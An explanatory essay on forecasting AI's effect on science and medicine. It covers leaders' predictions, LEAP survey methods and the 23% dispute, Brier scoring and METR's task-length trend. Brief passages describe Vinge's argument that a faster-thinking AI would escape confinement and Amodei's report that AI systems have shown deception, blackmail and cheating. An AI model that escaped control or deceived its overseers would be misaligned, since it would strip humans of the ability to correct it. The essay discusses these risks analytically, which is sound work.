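# Forecasting When AI Will Advance Science and Medicine, and Whether Its Risks Can Be Left for Later

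## What is being predicted, and why the two predictions are linked

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does mental work, such as proving a theorem, reading a scan or writing a program. Heads of AI companies, many researchers and some of the public predict that AI will soon bring decades' worth of scientific and medical progress in a few years. Some also predict that the dangers of AI can be left for later, because future technology, perhaps AI itself, will deal with them.

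A person can hold either prediction without the other. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But he wrote the essay to call for slower improvement of AI models, so that work on preventing harm can keep up.

### Where the predictions come from

Early forms of both predictions appear in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a statistician, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion"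 would leave human intelligence far behind, so people would never need to invent anything more.

Good wrote that the machine is "the last invention that man need ever make" only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition contains an early form of the prediction about risk, since the method of control comes from the machine. It also contains the main difficulty with that prediction, because the machine has to be docile before it can help, so people need some control over it before they get the instructions for controlling it. The condition is easily left out, as in Gizmodo, where a quotation of the passage ends after the words "need ever make".

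Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He included its condition and Good's forecast that someone would, more probably than not, build the machine within the twentieth century, though nobody did. Vinge thought that Good had stopped short of the most disturbing consequences. He doubted that anyone could confine such a machine, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would eventually find a way out. He also argued that strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which human competition would then favour. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a forecast that is vaguer than Good's and still open.

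Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, in 2010. In a lecture covered in the University of Cambridge's *Driving scientific discovery with AI* (2025), he recalled that the founders aimed to solve artificial intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. They began with games. DeepMind later built AlphaFold2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and ran it on all 200 million proteins known to science. Hassabis now hopes to shorten drug development from an average of ten years to months or even weeks.

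In Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview by a senior Google executive, Hassabis wants researchers to study AI's limits and risks using the scientific method and to set guardrails accordingly. He contrasts this with a hacker's habit of "building first and asking questions later". He does not conclude that "everything else" includes the dangers of AI, although the phrase does if read literally.

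From 2024, the heads of AI companies predicted when the technology itself would arrive. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei thought that it could come as early as 2026 and then bring a "compressed 21st century" of biology. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys, collected other statements. Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that general AI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Hassabis said in August 2025 that it was perhaps five to ten years away, possibly at the lower end of that range. These forecasts are not all about quite the same thing.

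### What the terms mean

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or beats skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. In the interview with Manyika, Hassabis uses a stricter definition that requires every cognitive ability of the human mind, because the brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. As one test, he suggests training a system on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

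In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei defines his term "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct laboratory equipment and people. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition includes the number of copies and their speed, whereas a single slow machine could count as general AI.

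Brain-inspired AI takes its design from what scientists know about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and thought its designers would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both. Today's leading models run on artificial neural networks, though these resemble living brains only loosely. Whole brain emulation would instead run a detailed copy of one particular brain in software.

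Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Developers cannot program those aims in directly. Amodei compares training a model to growing something rather than building it, and lists deception, blackmail and cheating among the behaviours researchers have already seen in AI systems.

The risks fall into three main kinds:

- Misuse: a person or government uses AI to do harm, for example to attack computer networks, make a biological weapon or seize power.
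- Accidents: an AI system does harm that nobody wanted, through a fault or because people relied on it for something it does badly.
- Loss of human control: an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend, and they can no longer correct or stop it.

Amodei's own list also has economic disruption, such as mass unemployment, and the indirect effects of very fast change.

### Who makes the forecasts

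To forecast what AI will do for medicine, a person needs to estimate how fast AI will improve and understand how laboratories work and how drugs reach patients, and hardly anyone knows all of these subjects well.

Company leaders see models before anyone outside does. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers-advice organisation, says they have the best view of the next generation of AI, but that it is unclear what they mean by AGI. Leaders also use their predictions to raise money, recruit staff and lobby governments. Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse his company of hype and of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that favour itself. Outsiders should therefore want evidence they can check, although such interests do not make a forecast wrong.

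University AI researchers know the methods and their weak points, but few have run a clinical trial. They have less of a stake in any one company, though their funding and standing rise as the field becomes more important.

Biologists, chemists and physicians know where research gets stuck. Amodei, who trained as a biologist, concedes that many biologists have long doubted that AI will change much. They usually object that AI can analyse data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that they are picturing a tool for analysis, whereas the AI he has in mind would also plan and run the experiments. The sceptics' experience is a better guide to the slow parts of the work than his argument is, but their experience of AI is with older and much weaker systems, and they too have careers at stake.

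Superforecasters are people who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. They are practised at turning vague impressions into probabilities, and few depend on AI for a living. However, 80,000 Hours points out that they proved their skill on current events over short periods, and that it may not carry over to distant and radically new events. They are also not wholly disinterested. Good Judgment, which maintains the list of superforecasters and sells their forecasts, objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) to a summary of when they expect AI to beat them at forecasting.

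Prediction platforms are websites such as Metaculus that collect probabilities from volunteers and score them once the outcome is known. Anyone can join, and questions about AI tend to attract people who are already interested in AI. Members of the public have the least technical knowledge, but the results will affect them as patients, workers and voters.

One survey puts the same questions to several of these groups. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, in June 2025, to set precise forecasts beside claims such as Hassabis's hope that AI may one day help cure all disease. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe its members at launch:

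| Group | Number | How the institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy experts | 119 | Staff of think tanks and research institutes |
| Computer scientists | 76 | Mainly much-cited authors and authors of top-rated conference papers |
| AI industry employees | 76 | Contributors to leading models and staff of well-funded companies |
| Economists | 68 | Leading economists, including specialists in AI and technology |
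| All experts | 339 | |
| Superforecasters | 60 | Good Judgment's list |
| Members of the US public | about 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in earlier studies |

The 339 are those who completed at least one of the first three surveys. Each survey has five or six questions, with written rules for deciding the answers. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The institute pays all participants and offers prizes for accuracy, which give people a reason to report what they believe instead of what they want others to believe.

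LEAP has no group of biologists or physicians, so on a question about new drugs its "experts" are mostly experts on AI and its effects. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI laboratories were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the responses to correct for these differences, and the overall results barely changed. This suggests that imbalances in the traits they could measure had little effect, though people may also have declined for reasons that were not recorded.

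The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its reporting of one LEAP question after launch, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The question asked people to predict what panel members would say in 2030 about the speed of AI progress, which is different from asking how fast progress will be. The panel's answers also depend on when they were given. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months before.

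### Why the order of arrival matters

The prediction that AI will bring decades of progress in a few years depends on AI doing all of a researcher's job. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that invents methods, chooses experiments and directs robots or human staff to carry them out. Each of these abilities also creates a risk. A system that understands disease well enough to design a cure may also be able to help design a weapon. If it can work unsupervised for weeks, it can go wrong during that time with nobody checking it. If millions of copies think many times faster than people, human staff can't read everything they produce.

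The link is weaker for narrow tools. AlphaFold, which learned from about 150,000 known protein structures, predicts new ones but cannot order chemicals or break into a computer. Medicine can gain from systems like this with little risk of losing control of them, although someone could still misuse a tool that designs biological molecules. But narrow tools leave most of the research to people, so they seem unlikely to deliver a century's progress in a decade on their own. Larger medical gains would rely more on the general abilities that make AI dangerous.

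In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on what developers do and is not a fixed chance of disaster. The risk of misuse depends on what safeguards they install and how they test them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. All of this takes time, so the danger depends heavily on whether the safeguards are ready when the abilities arrive.

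If a company built a virtual biologist next year and it designed an excellent cancer drug within a month, the drug would still have to go through human trials and get a regulator's approval. Someone who wanted to use the same model for an attack would need nobody's approval. Without deliberate effort, some of the harm could therefore arrive years before most of the cures. Amodei worries about this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). He proposes compulsory outside testing of the most advanced models, with government power to block unsafe ones, and wants drug regulators to be ready to accept faster methods once those methods work.

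People who would leave the risks for later are relying on AI becoming useful for defence and safety research before it becomes seriously dangerous. Some of that help is plausible. In the same essay, Amodei suggests that faster approval of new treatments could strengthen defences against biological attack. Help with controlling AI is harder to count on, because it has to come from a system that people already have reason to trust. But if the medical predictions are right, holding AI back until the safeguards are ready would also mean that people die whom earlier treatments could have saved. Amodei, who wants the slower pace, mentions that his father died of a disease only a few years before there was a cure for it.

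## How to turn a promise into a forecast that can be checked

How much medicine would lose by waiting for safeguards depends on how likely the promised cures are, and on when they would come. Most of the promises are too vague for anyone to say later whether they came true. A forecast that people can check has these parts:

- Event: what will happen, in words that a stranger could apply.
- Date: the last day on which the event would count.
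- Probability: how likely the forecaster thinks the event is, as a number.
- Condition: anything that has to happen first, if the forecast depends on it.
- Judge: the person, body or data source that decides the outcome, and the rules for deciding it. Forecasters call these rules the resolution criteria.

How a forecast is scored can depend as much on who judges the event as on the event itself. In LEAP's question on whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics, Murphy and colleagues count the answer as "no" unless the Clay Mathematics Institute reports a solution, so a correct proof alone is not enough.

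### "Within the next decade or so"

CBS's *60 Minutes* interviewed Demis Hassabis in April 2025. According to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), he thought an end to all disease was "within reach" and added, "Maybe within the next decade or so, I don't see why not." The blog Fanatical Futurist (2025) quotes another remark from the same interview, that "one day maybe" AI will help to cure all diseases. Murphy and colleagues quote only this second remark, which has no date, while CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* paraphrases the first. Readers could therefore find a ten-year forecast or none, depending on which article they read.

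The decade also moves, and if every retelling restarts it, the forecast never reaches a date when it can be checked. In June 2026, *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026) described Hassabis as believing that AI could help cure every disease "within the next decade", which now ends in 2036. A few months earlier, Fortune (2026) had written of his "15-year timeline" for a wider renaissance.

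Hassabis gave no probability, and the event itself is unclear. "All disease" could mean the few dozen illnesses that kill most people, or it could include thousands of rare genetic disorders and perhaps ageing. A cure could eliminate an illness or control it with daily pills. It could count as a cure once it works in a laboratory, once pharmacies stock it, or once it has reached the whole population. For hepatitis C, this last choice determines whether a predicted cure has arrived. The notes to Demsas's podcast *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026) cite evidence that antiviral drugs cure 95% of the patients who take them, but that two-thirds of patients do not get proper treatment.

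Here are three ways to rewrite the remark, all with a deadline of 31 December 2035:

| Strength | Event | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves an AI-designed drug for a disease that no approved drug could slow or cure in 2025 | The FDA's list of new drugs, plus five independent pharmacologists who decide whether AI designed it |
| Medium | For at least 10 of the 20 deadliest diseases of 2025, an approved treatment brings patients' five-year death rate down to that of other people their age | Published trials and the World Health Organization's figures on causes of death |
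| Strong | Disease kills people at less than a tenth of the 2025 rate, after adjustment for age | The World Health Organization's figures on causes of death |

Hassabis's words fit all three versions, yet a sensible person could think the weak version likely and the strong version close to impossible. The medium version needs five years of follow-up, so the treatments would have to reach trial patients by 2030. The strong version doesn't mention AI, so cleaner air or wider vaccination would count towards it. Anyone who wanted to credit AI would need another rule for deciding how much of the improvement was due to it.

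Hassabis accepts that a drug found by AI would still need clinical trials, and Nickson objected in his commentary that if the trials take ten years, the cure will too. This objection weakens the strong version most, because a treatment can't lower the world's death rate until long after it is approved.

### What counts as curing cancer

In a conversation at Stanford in 2026, Hassabis said his field must "stop talking in the hypothetical about curing cancer and actually cure cancer" (McDowell, 2026). Whether the field has cured cancer will depend on the measure used.

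The best-known measure is five-year survival, the share of patients who are alive five years after diagnosis. Demsas gives it as nearly 100% for breast cancer that has not spread and around 33% for breast cancer that has. She infers that if AI caught many cancers early, medicine would be well on its way to a cure, at least as epidemiologists see it. This is only partly right, because early treatment does save lives, but counting from an earlier diagnosis can also raise five-year survival without anyone living longer. Suppose a cancer kills every patient at 70. If a new scan finds it at 63 instead of 67, five-year survival rises from 0% to 100%, though every patient still dies at 70.

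Epidemiologists also speak of a "statistical cure" when patients as a group die no faster than similar people who never had the disease, though individual patients may still relapse. The table shows how four measures would change after each of three hypothetical advances.

| Measure | A drug that cures every patient | Earlier diagnosis, no better treatment | A vaccine that prevents most cancers |
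|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year survival | Rises to the level of people without cancer | Rises | Changes little |
| Death rate (cancer deaths per 100,000 people a year) | Falls almost to zero | Stays the same | Falls |
| Incidence (new cases per 100,000 people a year) | Stays the same | Rises, at least at first | Falls |
| Statistical cure | Yes | Can seem so at five years, but not with longer follow-up | No, for those who still fall ill |

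For a reader who wants to know whether fewer people will die of cancer, the best measure is the death rate, adjusted for age because older populations have more cancer. Its drawback is that it changes slowly, since many of this year's deaths come from cancers that doctors found years ago.

Demsas also notices that company leaders have different routes in mind. Hassabis is thinking of tools that speed up protein prediction and drug design, while Amodei is relying on AI that trains better AI until it can solve almost anything. Good results from a protein model are evidence for the first route but provide little evidence about the second.

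### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). The date of the first approval may depend on what counts as AI. Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial (the last and largest stage of human testing) in June 2026. IntuitionLabs traces the drug to physics-based modelling that began around 2016 and aimed at a target in the body that scientists already knew to be a good one. Some people would call that AI, and others computational chemistry. If any helpful software counts, AI has been discovering drugs for decades. BiopharmaTrend's *Beyond Legacy Tools* raises the same difficulty with AutoDock, a 36-year-old program that many drug companies use.

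LEAP asked its panel what percentage of the sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs, and products derived from them, in 2027, 2030 and 2040. The question required a definition of "AI-discovered", so a drug counts if its developers made significant use of AI in work that would probably not have happened without AI abilities developed after 2022. Staff of the Forecasting Research Institute will go through the FDA's list of new drugs and look for such use in each company's account of how it found the drug. If they cannot decide with confidence, they will consult at least five outside experts and follow the majority.

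This definition is useful because the FDA's list is public, companies report sales in dollars, and the 2022 cut-off excludes AutoDock and, most likely, zasocitinib. The starting value is 0%, although Murphy and colleagues warn that companies do not fully disclose their methods, so the true figure could be higher.

The main weakness of sales as a measure is that they reflect what buyers pay, so a cheap drug that saves many lives can count for less than an expensive one that saves few. A few very successful drugs also make up much of the total. In figures that LEAP gave its panel, the median new drug earns $260 million in its third year on the market, while the average is $600 million. One very successful drug could therefore change the answer a lot. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), several panelists raised the opposite possibility, that AI might mainly produce treatments for rare diseases, which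 would add little to total sales.

The test of what would have happened without recent AI will also get harder to apply. By 2040 AI may be part of all drug research, and then the share could approach 100% even if patients were no better off. A smaller fault is that "recently approved" covers only the year before the year in question in one place, and both years in another.

Panelists interpreted the definition of "AI-discovered" differently. Most of those with high forecasts read it broadly, while those with low forecasts tended to doubt that older and narrower methods would count. Part of their disagreement was therefore about what the term meant, and evidence about medicine would not resolve that part.

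### Forecasts with a condition

A conditional forecast applies only if something else happens first. In 2024 Amodei predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2032, the ten years end in 2042. Someone who counts ten years from 2024 instead will expect the results in 2034 and wrongly conclude that the forecast failed when they don't appear.

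By September 2026 Amodei was writing of "the next five to ten years", which makes sense if he thinks powerful AI is here or very close. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reported this as a plain ten-year forecast. A reader who expects powerful AI much later than Amodei can accept all his claims about biology and still reject that date.

To get from a conditional forecast to an ordinary one, multiply each probability by the chance that it applies, and add the results. Suppose a reader gives a 60% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035. If it does, the reader gives a 50% chance that most major diseases are curable by 2045, and if it does not, 5%. The overall chance for 2045 is then

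0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.32

or 32%. A headline that gave the 50% without its condition would overstate the reader's confidence by more than half.

If the condition is never met, the forecast is void, neither right nor wrong. This is fair, but it lets a forecaster explain away a lack of cures by saying that *real* powerful AI has not arrived yet. The condition therefore needs its own date and probability, and someone to judge whether it has been met.

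### The dispute over LEAP's 23%

Even professional forecasters can lose track of what they asked. LEAP's first survey, in the summer of 2025, described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that rarely solves hard problems in a new way. With moderate progress, it is an effective collaborator. With rapid progress, it can match or surpass the best people in most fields, and autonomous AI researchers do years of research in days, weeks or months, producing advances such as cancer cures made for one patient.

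Experts in the survey predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for what had happened. On average, they answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. When the institute published the results in November 2025, it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) appeared within days. Its first objection was that even the slow scenario was ambitious, since it included robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, and that this might push people's answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, the survey paper's lead author, replied that "best match" also covered worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that scenario.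 Murphy agreed, however, that the report should have included the words "best match".

A week later, Bouchard raised the more serious objection that a share of votes is not a probability. If a model predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 70% or 90%, and is certainly not 55%. Murphy had defended using probabilities by citing research on questions that a group later settles by its own judgment.

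The blogger titotal then worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which separates three questions: how likely rapid progress is, how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer, and what share of the panel will pick it. The institute had asked for the share, but it described the question in a footnote as the chance that "rapid" would be the most common answer, and reported the result as the chance of rapid progress.

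The three questions can have quite different answers. In an example close to titotal's, an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90 of every 100 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 to choose it by mistake if it does not. On average, she should expect about 36% of the panel to choose "rapid" (0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20). If she still gave rapid progress a 23% chance but thought the panel was harder to impress, with 60 choosing "rapid" if it happens and 5 if it does not, her answer would be about 18%.

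By 2 December the institute had changed the report's wording, which now gives the average expert's prediction that 23% of panelists will say the world best matches the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about votes because they are easy to score. It said a direct question could not be scored, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, another of the paper's authors, added that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence and did not depend on this question.

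Both defences are reasonable, but the new wording cannot fix the answers already given. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Nobody knows how many panelists gave a share of votes and how many gave a probability, so the 23% is weak evidence of how likely experts thought rapid progress was. titotal suggested asking for that probability directly and adding questions about the panel's votes that the institute could score.

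### How to score a forecast

In the example above, 36% is the best answer only because LEAP scores this question by the square of the error. If it used the size of the error without squaring it, the expert would do best to answer 20%, the share she expects in the more likely case. Since the scoring rule affects which answer scores best, a good rule should reward people for saying what they believe.

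The Brier score does this for yes/no questions. For each question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not), and square the result. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which is the worst. Some writers add the errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles every score, so it helps to check which version a source uses.

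Suppose three people answer five questions about the coming year. Each cell gives the probability, with the squared error in brackets.

| Question | Outcome | Enthusiast | Fence-sitter | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed drug starts a Phase III trial | Yes | 95% (0.0025) | 50% (0.25) | 80% (0.04) |
| The FDA approves an AI-designed drug | No | 90% (0.81) | 50% (0.25) | 30% (0.09) |
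| An AI-designed vaccine goes on sale | No | 80% (0.64) | 50% (0.25) | 20% (0.04) |
| An AI model beats biologists on a named test | Yes | 95% (0.0025) | 50% (0.25) | 60% (0.16) |
| A regulator accepts simulated patients in place of a trial | No | 70% (0.49) | 50% (0.25) | 10% (0.01) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.389** | **0.250** | **0.068** |

The enthusiast was the most confident about both events that happened, but still did worse than someone who answered 50% every time. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It also rewards people for stating the probability they believe. If a person believes an event has probability *q* but states *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. If the score used the plain error instead, someone who thought an event 60% likely would get the best expected score by saying 100%.

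Brier scores are comparable only when people answer the same questions, because even an unskilled forecaster can get a good (low) score on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. Checking this takes at least dozens of forecasts, so five questions aren't enough. Forecasts can also be well calibrated without being very useful. Suppose 40 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 40% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another gives a 70% chance to 50 of the events, of which 35 happen, and a 10% chance to the other 50, of which 5 happen. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but gets a better score of 0.15, and the forecasts are more useful because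 they separate likely events from unlikely ones.

### Scoring a range of dates

Company leaders often give a range, as Hassabis did when he said general AI was five to ten years away. At Stanford in 2026 he put it at around 2030, plus or minus a year. No one can score a range without a probability, because a forecaster who says "2030 to 2035" might be almost certain or might only be giving a best guess.

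One solution is to turn the range into several yes/no forecasts. Suppose a forecaster explains that "2030 to 2035" means a 10% chance by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2035. If the event happens in 2034, the outcomes are no, no and yes. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.01, for an average of 0.09. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2035, the last error is 0.81 and the average rises to about 0.36. This method gives a first result at the end of 2029. But the three answers all concern one event, so they are much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than answers to three unrelated questions would be.

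Another method scores the range as a whole. The penalty is the width of the range in years, plus an extra penalty if the event falls outside it. For a range meant to have an 80% chance of being right, the standard extra penalty is ten points for each year of the miss. If the event comes in 2037, "2030 to 2035" gets a penalty of 5 + 10 × 2 = 25 points, while "2028 to 2045" gets 17. The wider range does better here because it allowed for more uncertainty and so included 2037.

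LEAP collects ranges for quantities in much the same way. It asks each panelist for a middle estimate, a low figure that they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and a high figure that they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding. For the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030, the experts' median middle estimate was 18% and their median low figure was 9%.

### Long-range forecasts

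Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040. By then the forecaster may have retired and the key terms may have changed meaning. A prize for accuracy may also be too distant to affect how hard anyone thinks about the forecast. A person might make hundreds of forecasts about next year, but general AI will arrive only once, so luck can decide whether a forecast of its arrival is right.

Researchers use three substitutes while they wait, and each has a weakness.

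**Short-run indicators** are nearer events that should happen first if the long-range forecast is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares one-year forecasts of AI test scores with the results, and finds the median forecast mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. That is some reason to listen to those forecasters, but test scores a year ahead are much easier to forecast than society in 2040. For Hassabis's remark, a natural indicator is the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company he runs. In November 2026 Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding, and Hassabis said the money would help move its first treatments *towards* clinical trials. The date when a patient first receives one would be easy to check. However, an indicator is most useful when believers and sceptics expect different results, and both might expect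 trials to start.

In **repeated surveys**, the same people answer the same question at intervals. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with LEAP for the first time in spring 2026, on AI's impact on society by 2040. It also asked when the "rapid progress" scenario would arrive, which is closer to the direct question that titotal wanted. Repetition shows whether people change their minds as evidence comes in, and in which direction, but not whether they are getting closer to the truth, because a popular view can sway a whole panel even if it is wrong.

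**Forecasts of the panel's later judgment** led to the 23% dispute, and LEAP uses them in other questions too. One asks what share of expert panelists will agree, in January 2031, that faults such as invented facts or poor memory are still serious limitations of AI. No official statistic covers this, but the panel's vote gives a definite answer, so the institute can reward accuracy. However, it rewards people for predicting their colleagues' views, which may be wrong. The institute decided that another question, on how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of inventions from the windshield wiper to the wheel, was too subjective to score, and instead offered ten $200 prizes for the best explanations.

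## When general or brain-inspired AI might arrive

Amodei counts the years in his biology forecast from the arrival of powerful AI, so predicting the date of any cure first requires predicting when that AI will arrive. Forecasters do this by asking experts, extending a measured trend, or estimating how much computing a brain does and when companies could afford that much. Their estimates range from 2027 to the next century.

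### Surveys and prediction platforms

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, was the largest of its kind. Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each gave three pairs of years and probabilities, for example 10% within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The result was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, the date for a 50% chance was 2060.

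The survey asked other respondents about occupations instead of tasks. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the answers should have been close, but the 50% date was 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why. One possible reason is that these respondents had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. The form of the question also mattered. People who named a year for each probability gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 17 years, while people who named a probability for each year reached 50% at 34 years. Because the answers depend so much on wording, 2047 is a rough measure of opinion, and it predates most of today's AI systems.

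The Forecasting Research Institute put a stricter question to LEAP's panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (better than nine in ten colleagues, by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the same human labour.

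Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, and their median year was 2047.

The 2050 figure is easy to misread because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, and it passes 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions. The panel might also take years to agree that AGI had arrived. A footnote in the institute's summary adds to the confusion by using a different standard for AGI, which is beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

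Forecasters on Metaculus expect general AI much sooner. According to the newsletter *AGI Timelines* (2026), their median forecast in February 2026 was 2031, and they gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2027. In 2020 the median had been 2060. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert questioners, do well on set examinations and programming problems, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

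### Extending the trend in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Staff collect more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a program can check.
2. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks against the clock. The average of their successful times is the length of the task, and METR estimates the rest.
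3. An AI model tries each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's "time horizon".
5. METR plots the time horizons of successive models against their release dates and works out how long the horizon takes to double.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard a task is for a person. The AI usually finishes it several times faster.

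In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, and about every 131 days since 2023. METR added much longer tasks in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

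To turn the trend into a date, a forecaster chooses a target length, counts the doublings needed to reach it and multiplies that number by the doubling time. The table starts from 40 hours in November 2026.

| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 196.5 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month's work (167 hours) | 2.1 | Mid-2027 | End of 2027 |
| A year's work (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | Summer 2028 | End of 2029 |
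| Ten years' work (20,000 hours) | 9.0 | Summer 2029 | Autumn 2031 |

Nobody knows which row, if any, corresponds to general AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough for AI to take over all of a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would be.

Errors in measuring the horizon matter less than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A consistent error in those estimates could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the latest pace it would move the dates by only about four months.

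A more serious problem is that the trend may not carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on METR's trend, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated length was 33 times that of the tasks AI completed at OpenAI and 41 times that of those at Google. A constant gap of 33 times would delay every date in the table by about 18 months. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026. If AI keeps improving more slowly at real work than METR's trend implies, the delay will grow too.

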